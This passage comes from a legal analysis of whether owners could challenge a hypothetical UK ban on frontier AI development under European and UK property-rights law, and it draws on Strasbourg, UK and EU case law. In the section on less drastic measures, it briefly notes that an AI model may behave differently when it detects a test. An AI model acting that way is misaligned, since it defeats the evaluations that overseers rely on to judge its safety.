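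Stanko also won a separate point about the suspension of her licence. The licensing law listed the grounds for revoking a licence and did not mention suspension, so the court held that ministers had acted without a proper legal basis. This point would help an AI developer less, because the ASI Security Bill expressly gives the Home Secretary the power to suspend work.

The three complaints were among five that the court put to the Ukrainian government together as *Maxbet Entertainment Group PLC and Maxbet TOV v. Ukraine* (2017). The Maxbet companies, one Cypriot and one Ukrainian, had a licence that ran until May 2011. Unlike the other owners, they had not sued in Ukraine, and the court asked whether they had exhausted the remedies there. An AI developer should therefore sue in the domestic courts first unless it can show that doing so would be pointless.

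### Three Hungarian closures

László Vékony's family had sold tobacco in their grocery in Sopron since 1994, and it made up about a third of their turnover. To reduce smoking among children, Hungary made tobacco retail a state monopoly in September 2012 and cut the number of outlets from about 42,000 to about 6,800. Vékony applied for one of the new licences. The state company that awarded them turned him down in April 2013 without giving reasons, and he had to stop selling tobacco by mid-July. Wholesalers had to buy back his stock, but the state paid him nothing. Without tobacco, the shop was no longer profitable, and the family closed it.

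In *Vékony v. Hungary* (2015), the Strasbourg court held that ten months was not enough notice for a business that had sold tobacco for nearly twenty years. Vékony also had less than three months' notice that he would not get a new licence. The court criticised the lack of compensation, the constant changes to the law and the absence of any way to challenge the refusal. It awarded him €15,000, the full amount he had claimed apart from legal costs.

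Judges Robert Spano and Jon Fridrik Kjølbro agreed with the result but wrote separately. They stressed that states have no general duty to pay compensation for a control of use, even when they withdraw a licence, and said the award was meant to replace the profit Vékony would have made during a reasonable transition period. Their explanation fits the later cases well, in which the court has usually awarded much less than the value of the lost business.

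*Könyv-Tár Kft and Others v. Hungary* (2018) concerned three private companies that had supplied schoolbooks to schools in a competitive market. A law published in December 2011 gave schoolbook distribution to a state-owned company from the school year beginning in September 2013. The government said this would save public money, but the state company received a guaranteed margin of 20%, whereas the private distributors had earned 11% to 16%. The court did not decide whether the aim was legitimate, because it found the burden on the companies excessive in any case.

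The schoolbook companies had about eighteen months to adjust, much longer than Vékony had, but they still won. The state company took over all their customers and never invited them to bid for the work it subcontracted. They could not rebuild the business in another trade, and the state offered neither compensation nor a way to seek it in court. The judges also noted that distributing schoolbooks was not dangerous and had not previously been regulated, so the companies had no reason to expect a state monopoly.

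In a separate judgment, *Könyv-Tár Kft and Others v. Hungary* (2021), the court awarded the companies a total of €758,000. They had claimed about €2.45 million. Judge Krzysztof Wojtyczek dissented from both judgments, arguing that the distributors had captive customers and had already profited from a distorted market. Judge Egidijus Kūris voted to find a violation in *Könyv-Tár* but agreed with much of this criticism, including that the majority had not clearly explained what it meant by a clientele.

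*Pannon Plakát Kft and Others v. Hungary* (2022) concerned roadside advertising hoardings outside towns. On 30 December 2010 Hungary published a ban on installing large new hoardings, which took effect two days later. Further changes extended the ban to existing hoardings, and in August 2012 the law gave owners less than two months to remove them. The companies that pursued the case had earned between 20% and 97% of their 2010 income from the affected hoardings, which had no other commercial use and could be sold only for parts.

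The government argued that hoardings distract drivers, and the court accepted road safety as a legitimate aim. But the rules had been largely stable for more than ten years, so the ban was unexpected, and the government did not explain why it could not have allowed more time. Road safety was not an exceptional circumstance that would justify such a short transition. The court awarded four companies €690,000 between them, out of about €2.2 million claimed for financial loss.

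### Closures that did not breach the Convention

In *Tre Traktörer*, the Swedish authorities withdrew a restaurant's alcohol licence after finding irregularities in its accounts for alcohol sales. The restaurant had to stop serving alcohol almost immediately and soon closed. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that the measure was severe but thought the state's interest in controlling alcohol outweighed the burden on the company. In *Vékony*, the court noted that the applicant, unlike this company, had not been at fault.

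The gravel company in *Fredin* had broken no rules, but its owners could have known from the law that they might lose their permit without compensation. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, Swedish law allowed the authorities to revoke such a permit without compensation after ten years, and this rule was already several years old when the owners began investing. The authorities also gave them three years to wind down, and then another eleven months.

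The British government acted much faster in *Pinnacle Meat Processors* (1998). In March 1996 ministers announced that BSE, a brain disease of cattle, had probably caused a fatal illness in people. Within days they banned the use of cattle heads for food, which ended the trade of companies that removed meat from the heads. The former European Commission of Human Rights rejected the companies' complaint. The Strasbourg court has since distinguished the case from the Hungarian closures because the trade was dangerous and the owners received some compensation.

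*Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v. the United Kingdom* (2000), a companion case to *Denimark*, arose from the handgun ban that followed the 1996 Dunblane school shooting. The state paid for surrendered handguns, and for accessories with no other lawful use, but did not compensate dealers for lost goodwill or future trade. The court rejected the dealer's complaint. It later said in *Pannon Plakát* that gun law had become steadily stricter over a long period, so dealers could see that a ban was possible.

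The mussel company in *O'Sullivan McCarthy* received no compensation and very little notice, but it could resume its normal business the following year. As a commercial operator, it should also have realised that the Court of Justice's ruling against Ireland might lead to restrictions.

### What separates the two groups

The table compares the nine cases. The awards exclude legal costs.

| Case | Activity and reason for the measure | Notice | What the owner kept | Payment by the state | Result |
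|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Svit Rozvag* | Gambling; crime and addiction | 40 days, mostly with licences suspended | Equipment with little resale value | None | Breach; €493,500 for three owners |
| *Vékony* | Tobacco sales; smoking among children | 10 months | The rest of a shop that then closed | None | Breach; €15,000 |
| *Könyv-Tár* | Schoolbook distribution; public spending | 18 months | The companies, without their school customers | None | Breach; €758,000 for three owners |
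| *Pannon Plakát* | Roadside advertising; road safety | 2 days for new hoardings, under 2 months to remove old ones | Hoardings saleable for parts, and any other business | None | Breach; €690,000 for four owners |
| *Tre Traktörer* | Serving alcohol; alcohol policy | Almost none | A restaurant that soon closed | None | No breach |
| *Fredin* | Gravel extraction; nature conservation | Nearly 4 years | The land and the gravel | None | No breach |
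| *Pinnacle* | Meat from cattle heads; BSE | Days | Premises and equipment | Some, as later judgments describe it | No breach |
| *Ian Edgar* | Handgun sales; public safety | Months, after years of tighter gun law | Any trade in guns that remained legal | For guns and accessories, not goodwill | No breach |
| *O'Sullivan McCarthy* | Collecting mussels; nature conservation | Little | The right to resume later | None | No breach |

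The state paid nothing in three of the five cases it won, so compensation alone does not explain the results. The cases suggest that a state closing a lawful business should normally give the owner time to adjust, money or both. It can probably give neither if the owner broke the rules, the law had given clear warning, or the closure is short and partial.

#### Warning and reliance

Owners have weak claims if they invested under a law that already allowed the state to stop them. In *Svit Rozvag*, Ukraine relied on *McKenna v. Ireland* (1991), a case about a gambling licence that the county council could revoke whenever it wished. Ukraine also argued that the Irish owner must have known that many people disapproved of gambling. The Strasbourg court replied that Ukrainian licences were different because the state could revoke them only on limited grounds. Public disapproval alone therefore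 seems weak evidence that an owner should have expected a ban.

An owner's case is stronger if the legal framework had been stable, as in *Pannon Plakát*, and weaker if the state had already been tightening the rules, as in *Ian Edgar*. The court made the same distinction in *C.A. Zrt. and T.R. v. Hungary* (2020). A government may therefore find a ban easier to defend if it first regulates the industry in stages.

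#### Danger and urgency

The owner of a dangerous business has more reason to expect restrictions. In *Könyv-Tár*, the judges listed three considerations for cases about lost customers and professions: whether rules already applied to the business, whether its dangers had traditionally led to restrictions, and whether the owner could continue at least part of the activity for a time.

But a safety aim does not always justify acting in haste. Hungary lost *Pannon Plakát* even though the court accepted that hoardings could cause accidents, and it lost *Vékony* despite the harm tobacco does. *Pinnacle* differs because the British government was reacting to a possible threat to people's lives that it had just learned of. If it had known about the danger for ten years before banning cattle heads overnight, the result might have been different.

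#### Who takes over the trade

The eighteen months' notice in *Könyv-Tár*, nearly twice as long as in *Vékony*, is the hardest fact to reconcile with a rule about transition periods. The best explanation is that time could not help the distributors much, because the state had taken all their customers and their experience was of little use elsewhere. The state also continued the activity through its own company. A government that bans an activity for everyone, including itself, can more easily argue that the owners' loss was necessary.

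*Vékony* supports this explanation, because other shops went on selling tobacco under the new licences and previous licence holders received no priority. Ukraine's gambling ban shows that a ban on everyone can still breach the Convention, although lotteries remained legal.

#### Loss and other uses

Owners have a better case if the measure destroys most of their income and their equipment has no other use. Svit Rozvag said it sold its gambling machines for about 2% of their book value. The court did not reimburse the difference, because the company had not shown what used machines were worth before the ban. It did order Ukraine to repay the cost of special cash registers and tax software that the state had required the company to buy and that were useful only for gambling.

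A heavy loss does not by itself breach the Convention, as *Fredin* shows. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, the company in *S.A. Bio d'Ardennes* also lost its case, although it received no compensation for its slaughtered cattle. Because the company had broken the rules, the case would be a poor precedent against an owner who had done nothing wrong.

### Is compensation becoming the norm?

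Some scholars think the law is moving in owners' favour. Varga (2023) argues in *Are the Requirements for 'Control of Use' Changing?* that the Strasbourg court increasingly requires compensation even when the state has not deprived anyone of property. Varga sees *Pannon Plakát* as consolidating a change already visible in *Vékony*, and complains that the court has not set out clear criteria for when a state must pay. The article also cites the legal scholar Frankie McCarthy, who observed that the court tended to call a measure a control of use when it thought the losses did not merit compensation. If that was once the court's practice, the Hungarian cases depart from it.

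Varga is right that compensation now receives more attention in these cases. In all four breaches in the table, the Court counted the lack of compensation against the state. It did the same in *S.C. Antares Transport v. Romania* (2015), where the authorities had revoked the licences of companies that had broken no rule.

This does not mean that owners have a right to payment. The guide, which the court's registry updated in August 2025, still treats missing compensation as one factor that is not enough for a violation on its own. In *Pannon Plakát*, the court mentioned a compensation scheme as an example of how Hungary could have eased the burden of a short transition, which implies that other help might have been enough. Ireland won *O'Sullivan McCarthy* in 2018 without paying anything. Compensation seems to matter more than it did, but mainly when the state has also acted too fast.

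The breaches also come from a small group of states, and most of them involved poor procedure. Vékony received no reasons and could not appeal, and Ukraine's parliament gave no explanation for its speed. A British ban that followed a consultation and full debates would not have these faults, so it is difficult to know how well owners would do against a carefully prepared law.

Varga also thinks the court misread the Hungarian legislation. On Varga's account, the change in January 2011 affected only new hoardings. The court treated the power to remove a hoarding at its owner's expense as an immediate burden, but that power applied only to land belonging to the road. Removal elsewhere depended on an individual decision. Since 1988 the law had also allowed the state to restrict the use of roadside land without compensation. If this is correct, the ban was more gradual and predictable than the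 court believed. The criticism weakens *Pannon Plakát* as an example of a sudden ban, but it does not affect the principle the court applied to the facts as it understood them.

More recent rulings have not settled the question. *Scheffer* does not help because the Slovak businesses had received public money. There appears to be no Strasbourg judgment on the fur farming bans that many European countries have passed. Such a judgment would be useful because fur farms are lawful, specialised and hard to convert, and the objection to them is about morality rather than safety. For now, the most helpful decisions on long phase-outs come from national courts.

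### A frontier AI ban with three months' notice and no payment

If Parliament passed the ASI Security Bill as drafted, a British company that had been training frontier models would have three months to stop and would receive no compensation.

#### The owners' case

The notice would be shorter than in *Vékony* and much shorter than in *Könyv-Tár*. The government could argue that the industry had watched the Bill pass through Parliament for months before Royal Assent. But in *Svit Rozvag* and *Vékony*, the judges counted from the date parliament passed the law, so a court would probably not add those earlier months to the three months' notice.

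Developers could also argue that they had relied on a stable legal position. If ministers adopted a ban soon after rejecting one, developers would compare the change with the one in Ukraine, where policy moved from regulation to prohibition in two months. Their argument would be stronger if the government had meanwhile encouraged companies to build AI data centres in Britain. That encouragement could count in the fair balance, although it is not itself a possession.

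Developers could also argue that the state should compensate them for costs it imposed. Under clause 13 of the draft, ministers could require developers to buy testing equipment or security systems. If a later ban made these useless, *Svit Rozvag* suggests that the developer should recover what it had spent. These costs may be the easiest to claim, because they would be documented and clearly connected to the state's decision.

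The burden would be heaviest for a small company whose only business is developing frontier models. It might have years left on a contract for computing power. A court would probably see it as closer to the hoarding companies than to the Swedish gravel business, which had almost four years to close.

#### The government's case

The government would first argue that the ban is meant to prevent a threat to national security, which is more serious than distracted drivers or underage smoking. It would compare the ban to *Pinnacle*, where the government closed a trade within days to protect human life. The comparison would be fair if new test results had revealed an immediate threat, but weaker if ministers had been discussing the same risk for years.

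Most of the assets would also remain useful, since AI chips would still have other uses and buyers, whereas owners of hoardings and gambling machines were left with little more than scrap. A large company that kept selling its current models would lose only part of its business, at least at first. But those models would become outdated if foreign competitors continued to improve theirs, so a court would need to consider how long the remaining income would last.

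A ban on every developer would leave nobody in Britain to take over the trade, whereas the schoolbook law handed the owners' customers to a state company. The government would lose this advantage if it continued the same research itself.

The government would find it harder to show that the industry had been warned. Calls for a ban from campaigners and politicians are closer to the public disapproval of gambling than to the long series of British gun laws. Parliament could create a real warning by first introducing licences and stating in the law that ministers may withdraw them without compensation if the risk becomes unacceptable. A licence holder would then find it hard to claim surprise. The French homeowner in *Depalle* (2010) had the same difficulty because his permission to occupy public land by the sea had always been subject to withdrawal.

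The government's best argument for the short deadline is that a longer one could defeat the purpose of the ban. A training run can take only a few months, so a developer with two years' notice could finish several of the models that the law was meant to prevent. Varga similarly asks whether the companies should have been allowed to put up new hoardings during a longer transition. The Hungarian government offered no such explanation in *Pannon Plakát*. A British government that explained to Parliament why developers could not have more time would be in a much better position.

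#### Which side is stronger

The argument about the deadline justifies stopping dangerous training quickly, but not the rest of the Bill's timetable. The government could ban new training runs immediately and still give developers a year to renegotiate their contracts, move their chips to other work and find their staff new jobs. If it needed the whole business to stop within three months, it would have good reason to compensate developers for part of the transition period it could not allow. The judges who wrote separately in *Vékony* understood the award in much the same way.

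Under the current draft, a large developer with other products would probably lose, because it would keep valuable assets and most of its income. A cloud company whose chips could serve other customers would probably lose too. A small specialist developer would have a realistic chance, especially if ministers had encouraged its investment and Parliament had not discussed how such companies would cope. These predictions rest on cases about very different trades, and a court convinced of an imminent catastrophe might accept much more haste than it accepted from Hungary.

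The government could remove most of the remaining risk of a breach at modest cost. It could set different dates for new training and for winding down, refund spending its own rules had required, and create a fund for companies that could prove severe hardship. Ministers would also need to explain to Parliament why they had rejected longer deadlines and milder measures. The state would not have to compensate developers for the profits they expected from future models.

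A small developer might also not survive long enough to win. The schoolbook distributors applied to Strasbourg in 2013 and received their award in 2021. Two of the seven companies in *Pannon Plakát* had been dissolved by the time of the judgment, and the court struck out their complaints. One had assigned its claim to another company and the other to its shareholder, but the court refused to let either assignee take over the case, because the right to apply to it is not transferable property. The founders or creditors of a failing AI company should therefore avoid dissolving it while its claim is pending. A liquidator may be able to continue the case on the company's behalf, but investors who buy the claim would probably get nothing from Strasbourg.

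## How UK courts would review a ban

UK courts would make the final ruling in most disputes about a UK ban, since few small developers could wait eight years for a judgment from Strasbourg. UK judges apply A1P1 by asking four questions, which are more structured than the Strasbourg court's fair balance test but cover much the same issues.

Lord Reed set out the questions in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013):

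1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to the objective?
3. Could the state have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective?
4. Does the harm to the people affected outweigh the importance of the objective, to the extent that the measure will contribute to it?

The Treasury had ordered the British financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank it suspected of helping to finance Iran's weapons programmes. Lord Reed would have upheld the order, but most of the judges ruled against it because the Treasury had not explained why it singled out one bank when other Iranian banks posed the same problem, and had not let the bank put its case first. A company that received a suspension notice under the ASI Security Bill could make both complaints. They would be of little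 use against the development ban in clause 7, because it applies to everyone.

### What the ban is for

The government would have little trouble with the first question. National security is plainly important enough to justify limiting property rights, and published tests of AI systems would support the claim that these systems pose a risk.

How the court describes the ban's aim matters. Clause 1 of ControlAI's draft lists three purposes: preventing the development of superintelligence within the UK, monitoring and restricting its precursors, and making progress towards an international agreement. A ban on development in the UK clearly serves the first purpose. But the underlying aim is to protect people from danger, and owners would argue that the danger is much the same wherever the system is built.

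If the government relies on the narrow domestic aim, it will therefore pass the second question easily but have less to weigh against the owners' losses at the fourth. If it relies instead on preventing a global catastrophe, it has a great deal to weigh but must show that a British ban makes the catastrophe less likely.

### Whether a ban in one country achieves anything

Developers would argue that a ban would do little to reduce the risk, because other countries would go on building what Britain had banned. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Under clause 38, a company could close its London laboratory and continue in California. It would have to move people as well as chips, because the draft treats work as British if a substantial part of its technical or organisational steps takes place in Britain. Developers would say that Britain would then lose jobs and expertise,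 and that the risk might increase if the work moved somewhere with weaker safety rules.

Developers could quote statements made in the House of Lords to support their case. In one exchange, the government replied that AI risks "do not respect national borders" (Westminster Brief). In a February 2026 debate, a peer described the UK's smaller AI companies as being in a "global battle" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

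Supporters of the Bill have two replies. One is that the ban removes a domestic risk. Pinsent Masons reported that Sobel told the Commons a superintelligence developed in Britain would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". If Britain had no such system, no British laboratory could lose control of one, and nobody could steal its weights from a British server. But Sobel feared that the system would seize control of infrastructure and run influence operations, and a system in another country could attempt both over the internet.

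The other reply is that a national ban is a step towards a treaty. ControlAI presents its Bill as a first step. Clause 32 would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban with verification and inspection, and clause 33 would require at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. The UK chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and according to Stan, the letter from more than 70 parliamentarians asked Burnham to use that position to build a "coalition of the willing". Britain would presumably be more persuasive if it had already accepted the rule it was proposing.

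There is little evidence yet that other countries would follow. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until guidelines are in place (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Pinsent Masons had already judged that Sanders's proposal was unlikely to advance because it conflicted with the policy of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress.

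#### The ivory ban

The closest British precedent is the challenge to the Ivory Act 2018, which bans almost all dealing in ivory, including antiques. Friends of Antique Cultural Treasures (FACT), a company representing dealers and collectors, argued that selling old carvings in London did nothing to encourage elephant poaching in Africa. The Court of Appeal rejected its challenge in 2020. The court held that the government could act as a precaution even though direct evidence of a link was limited, and could consider the influence a strict British ban might have on other countries. Owners could still keep their ivory, give it away or leave it in a will, so the lack of compensation did not make the ban disproportionate.

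A government defending an AI ban would rely heavily on this case, in which the court accepted that setting an example can be a good reason for a law. The comparison is imperfect because Britain would be among the first countries to ban frontier AI, whereas it joined an existing movement against the ivory trade. China had already closed its legal ivory market when Parliament passed the Act, and the parties to the treaty on trade in endangered species had called for countries to close markets that contributed to poaching.

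#### The sanctions cases

The Supreme Court considered a similar objection in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). The government had frozen the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman, because of his links to the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich and to a steel and mining company. He argued that freezing his assets could not influence the war in Ukraine. Four of the five judges upheld the sanctions because sanctions work through their combined effect, so in their view the government did not have to show that freezing one man's assets would achieve anything alone.

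Lord Leggatt dissented. According to Dechert's *UK Supreme Court Sets a High Bar for Challenges to Sanctions Designations*, he thought the government had failed to show any rational connection between freezing Shvidler's assets and the objectives of the sanctions. The title of Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) compares his dissent to *Liversidge v Anderson*. In that wartime detention case, Lord Atkin alone refused to defer to the Home Secretary, and later judges accepted his view.

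The majority's reasoning would help a government that banned frontier AI alongside several other states. It would be less useful to a government acting alone, which could not rely on a combined effect. But the second question requires only a logical link between the measure and its aim, and a ban that reduces the number of laboratories by one or two probably has one. I therefore expect the objection to fail here but to be stronger at the fourth question, which concerns how much the measure will contribute to its aim.

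### Less drastic measures

The draft Bill is easiest to criticise on the third question because it contains milder measures: registers of who uses computing power, precautions such as filtering training data, and emergency directions. A developer would ask why Britain needs a ban as well.

The government could answer that all three depend on someone noticing the danger in time, and that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The wording of the question also helps the government, since an alternative counts only if it would not "unacceptably" compromise the aim. Judges are likely to accept this answer if officials compared the options before choosing. In the L1T case, about the forced sale of a broadband company, the High Court agreed with officials who had assessed a package of milder restrictions and concluded that only a sale would deal with the risk, despite its "high expected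 cost" to the owners.

The compulsory forfeiture clause would be much harder to defend. If a convicted developer had rented its chips, the government could wipe them and return them to the cloud company. Destroying them instead would not make anyone safer, since the cloud company could buy identical chips.

### How far judges defer

The width of the margin of judgement affects the answers to all four questions. In *R (SC) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021), a challenge to the rule limiting some benefits to two children per family, Lord Reed rejected a mechanical approach to the phrase "manifestly without reasonable foundation". He said judges should decide how wide a margin is appropriate in the circumstances.

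In practice this has made little difference to cases about security or economic policy. Lord Justice Newey summarised the position in *Adriatic Land 5* (2025), a dispute about a building safety law that stopped landlords from passing certain costs on to leaseholders. He said that where a particularly wide margin is appropriate, the ordinary approach gives the decision-maker the same latitude as the old formula. His examples of such areas included economic and social policy, national security and penal policy, and a frontier AI ban would involve all of them.

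Under *Shvidler*, judges must decide for themselves whether a measure is proportionate, and it is not enough that the minister's view was rational. But they must give special weight to the assessments of officials with expertise they lack, and Zybutz (2025), in *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects*, describes the resulting margin for the executive as wide. A Home Secretary who relied on tests by the AI Security Institute would therefore have a stronger claim to deference than one who overruled the Institute's experts.

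In February 2026, the Court of Appeal ruled on VAT on private school fees in *BYL and others v. The Chancellor of the Exchequer and others*. According to a briefing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the judges said that metaphors such as "margin" are "not legal tests to be applied by a court". They criticised the lower court for concentrating on the margin instead of working through the four proportionality questions. They then worked through the questions themselves and upheld the tax, giving weight to the money it raised and the administrative burden of changing it. A government could use the same reasoning to resist case-by-case exemptions from an AI ban, because they would be slow and expensive to assess.

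The schools also lost their A1P1 argument because their real complaint was about future income. The judges thought the argument would have been stronger if the tax had threatened to close a school, but the evidence did not show this. A company that develops only frontier models could probably produce evidence that a ban threatened to close it. The Supreme Court has since given the claimants permission to appeal on all grounds, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court grants permission to appeal dismissal of legal challenge*, so this part of the law may change.

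The other decision, *Dana Astra*, limits who can sue. Dana Astra, a Belarusian company under British sanctions, had no business or assets in the UK but claimed that it could have built up goodwill there. The Court of Appeal held that the company was outside the UK's jurisdiction for Convention purposes. Lord Justice Bean pointed out that otherwise any company in the world that wanted to trade in Britain could claim Convention rights. The Supreme Court refused permission to appeal on 29 July 2026 because it saw no arguable point of law (UK Supreme Court, *Permission to Appeal*, 2026). An American developer that had only planned a London laboratory would therefore have no claim, whereas one with a data centre in the UK would.

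The Court of Appeal reassessed proportionality from scratch in *BYL*, partly because the legislation was new and important to society, but refused to do so in *Dana Astra* because the effects on the company were largely theoretical. The first appeal about an AI ban would be much more like *BYL*, so developers who lost in the High Court would probably have proportionality fully reassessed on appeal.

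### The forced sale of Upp

The most important British authority for an AI developer is the Court of Appeal's 2025 decision in *L1T FM Holdings*, because the case involved national security, a technology business and a large uncompensated loss.

LetterOne is an investment group founded by Russian businessmen. In December 2020 its representatives met government officials to discuss buying a dormant broadband company, and a senior official said she "could not imagine" the government intervening. LetterOne bought the company for £100 the following month, renamed it Upp and started building a fibre network in the east of England. It planned to keep Upp until at least 2028 and expected annual revenue of £93 million by then.

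Parliament was then considering what became the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The Act lets ministers review acquisitions that threaten national security, including those made after 12 November 2020, the day after the government introduced the Bill. Ministers called in LetterOne's purchase of Upp in May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In December they ordered LetterOne to sell all of Upp because the Russian state might put pressure on LetterOne's ultimate owners.

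By the time of the sale, LetterOne had invested £143.7 million. Bidders knew it had to sell, and only Virgin Media O2 made a viable offer. LetterOne accepted and kept the proceeds, but said they were far below Upp's true value. It asked for the difference between the sale price and the fair market value, but not for its past investment or future profits.

LetterOne argued that it had done nothing wrong and that paying it would not have weakened national security at all. Lord Justice Singh saw some force in its criticisms of the High Court's reasoning, but he dismissed the appeal, and the other two judges agreed. He was inclined to see the order as a control of use, since the Act regulates who may own sensitive companies. He was willing to assume that it was a deprivation, and still found it proportionate for these reasons:

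- LetterOne had sold Upp on the open market, chosen the buyer and kept the price.
- The wide margin on national security also covers compensation. Parliament had included compensation schemes in other Acts, such as the 1977 nationalisation of aircraft and shipbuilding companies, and had chosen not to include one here.
- Section 30 of the Act lets ministers give financial assistance, for example in cases of hardship.
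- Working out a fair market value would be slow and complicated, and could delay action against a security risk.
- No Strasbourg judgment required a state to make up the loss from a forced sale, and British courts should not go further than they are confident Strasbourg would.

LetterOne received nothing under section 30. Ministers had refused its request for assistance, which its lawyers said was for the cost of running Upp until the sale. LetterOne did not challenge the refusal, so the judges did not consider whether it was lawful. The power to pay still seems to have counted in the government's favour.

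The UK Supreme Court granted permission to appeal in *R (on the application of L1T FM Holdings UK Limited and another)* in March 2026 and heard the appeal on 10 November, but had not published a judgment by late November. According to the court's case page, the issue is whether the state may deprive an owner of property without ensuring that they recover its market value, where ensuring this would not undermine the policy.

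#### How an AI developer would distinguish it

A developer's best argument is that the ASI Security Bill has no equivalent of section 30. A court could not assume that ministers would help in cases of hardship if Parliament had given them no power to do so. The government could remove this argument by adding a short clause, and the L1T judgment gives it a good reason to do so.

The developer could also argue that it had nothing to sell. In LetterOne's case the problem was who owned Upp, so a change of owner solved it and Upp stayed in business. A development ban targets the activity itself, so no British buyer could continue it. This argument works for partly trained models and specialist staff teams, but not for chips, which the developer could sell much as LetterOne sold Upp. The argument is also risky, because the more clearly the danger comes from the developer's own work, the less sympathy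 a judge may have for its losses.

The concern about delay is weaker for a ban because Parliament could stop the dangerous work immediately and value the losses and settle compensation afterwards. However, LetterOne could have made much the same argument, and the Supreme Court may address it.

Timing is more difficult, because LetterOne bought Upp when a government Bill was already before Parliament. Most developers invested before anyone had introduced a ban, and even those who have invested since September 2026 did so while the government opposed one. But the High Court considered that large investors in national infrastructure should expect to lose money when security risks change. The government would argue that companies that publicly warn of the dangers of their own products should expect the same.

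If the Supreme Court finds for LetterOne, the ruling will mainly help owners who lose their property altogether, such as a cloud company whose rented chips the state destroys. It will do less for a developer that keeps its chips but is subject to a control of use. If LetterOne loses, a developer will struggle to obtain full market value for anything it has been able to sell.

### The salmon fisherman

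*R (Mott) v Environment Agency* (2018) is the best British case for owners. Mr Mott leased a salmon fishery on the Severn estuary and had caught about 600 fish a year on average. To protect the River Wye's salmon, the Environment Agency limited him to 30 fish in 2012, 23 in 2013 and 24 in 2014, without compensation.

The Supreme Court held that imposing the limits without compensation breached A1P1. They had removed at least 95% of the benefit of Mott's fishing right, and Lord Carnwath considered them closer to a deprivation than to a mere control. The Agency had not considered the effect on Mott's livelihood, and he bore much more of the burden than the anglers who fished the same river system. Lord Carnwath stressed that the facts were exceptional and that authorities protecting the environment do not generally have to compensate owners for restricting the use of their property.

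A small developer whose only business is frontier models could claim to have lost as much as Mott did, but a general ban would not single it out as the Agency's limits did him. The case would be more useful for challenging a suspension notice or emergency direction addressed to one company. It also suggests that the Home Secretary should consider the effect on the owner before issuing a suspension notice, a step the draft does not require.

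### What a court could order

If an owner's loss comes from the Act itself, a judge would first try to interpret the Act compatibly with A1P1. The Supreme Court did this in *R v Waya* (2012) with a law that required judges to confiscate the proceeds of crime. It read in an exception for cases where confiscation would be disproportionate, and Parliament later added that exception to that law. A court could read the same exception into the forfeiture duty in clause 17, which would protect many innocent owners without amending the Bill.

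The prohibitions in clauses 7 and 14 leave less room for interpretation. A judge could not turn a ban into a licensing scheme or create a compensation fund. A court could at most make a declaration of incompatibility, which would leave the Act fully in force. A Crown Court judge cannot make that declaration, so a developer on trial for breaking the ban would have to seek one on appeal, and its conviction would stand even if it got one. After a declaration, ministers could amend the Act by a fast-track order. Governments have usually changed the law after a declaration, but a government that believed the ban was preventing a catastrophe might well refuse.

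Owners have better remedies against ministerial decisions, which a court can usually quash. The court can award damages only if they are needed to give the owner just satisfaction, and it must take account of the principles the Strasbourg court applies to its own awards. A company seeking judicial review must apply promptly, normally within three months.

On appeal, LetterOne sought a declaration that it was entitled in principle to compensation, and no longer asked the judges to cancel the sale order. The High Court would then have worked out the amount. A developer could do the same with a suspension notice, accepting that the government may shut its system down and disputing only who should pay. Judges may find that easier to grant, because they would not have to second-guess a decision about national security. But it would not work against the statutory ban itself, because passing an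 Act of Parliament does not count as an unlawful act by a public authority.

### Britain's membership of the Convention

The UK is still a party to the Convention and the Human Rights Act is in force, but both could change before a frontier AI ban reached the courts. In October 2025 the Conservative Party made leaving the Convention its policy, and Reform UK also wants to leave.

A state can leave the European Convention on Human Rights on six months' notice, but it remains responsible for anything it did before its departure took effect. Owners who had already suffered losses under a ban could therefore still complain to the Strasbourg court. British courts would keep applying A1P1 until Parliament separately repealed or amended the Human Rights Act.

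Without either, owners would have to rely on the common law. English judges presume that Parliament does not intend to take property without compensation unless it says so clearly. This presumption would help an owner whose chips or weights the state had taken for itself, but it does not normally extend to restrictions on use, so it would do very little for a developer who kept its property and lost only the right to use it for frontier AI.

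## How the EU courts would review a ban under Article 17

An owner's chances of defeating a ban in court would depend partly on who adopted it. The EU legislature could prohibit frontier development in all 27 member states, the European Commission could act against a single model under the AI Act, or one member state could pass its own ban. Judges would probably be strictest with the member state and most lenient with the EU legislature.

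### Who could adopt a ban

An EU ban would probably rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the sake of the single market and is also the main legal basis of the AI Act. Developers could object that a ban on dangerous AI is a security measure, and that the treaties leave national security to the member states. The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from the Czech Republic against the 2017 changes to the Firearms Directive, which banned some semi-automatic weapons (C-482/17, 2019). The EU can legislate for public safety under Article 114 as long as the legislation also deals with obstacles to trade between member states.

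Article 93 of the AI Act gives the Commission its power over a single general-purpose model. The Commission can ask the provider to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawing a model means ending its supply, and recalling it means getting it back from customers or taking it out of service. Any request must be necessary and appropriate.

The Commission can ask for risk reduction only if its evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The article does not repeat this condition for a withdrawal, even though a withdrawal is more drastic. A developer would argue that judges should apply the condition there too. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

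Article 93 is much narrower than a frontier AI ban, because the AI Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could use Article 93 to have a model withdrawn from the EU market, but not to stop a laboratory from training the next one. The provider would also keep the weights and could still sell the model elsewhere, so a court would almost certainly treat a withdrawal as a control of use.

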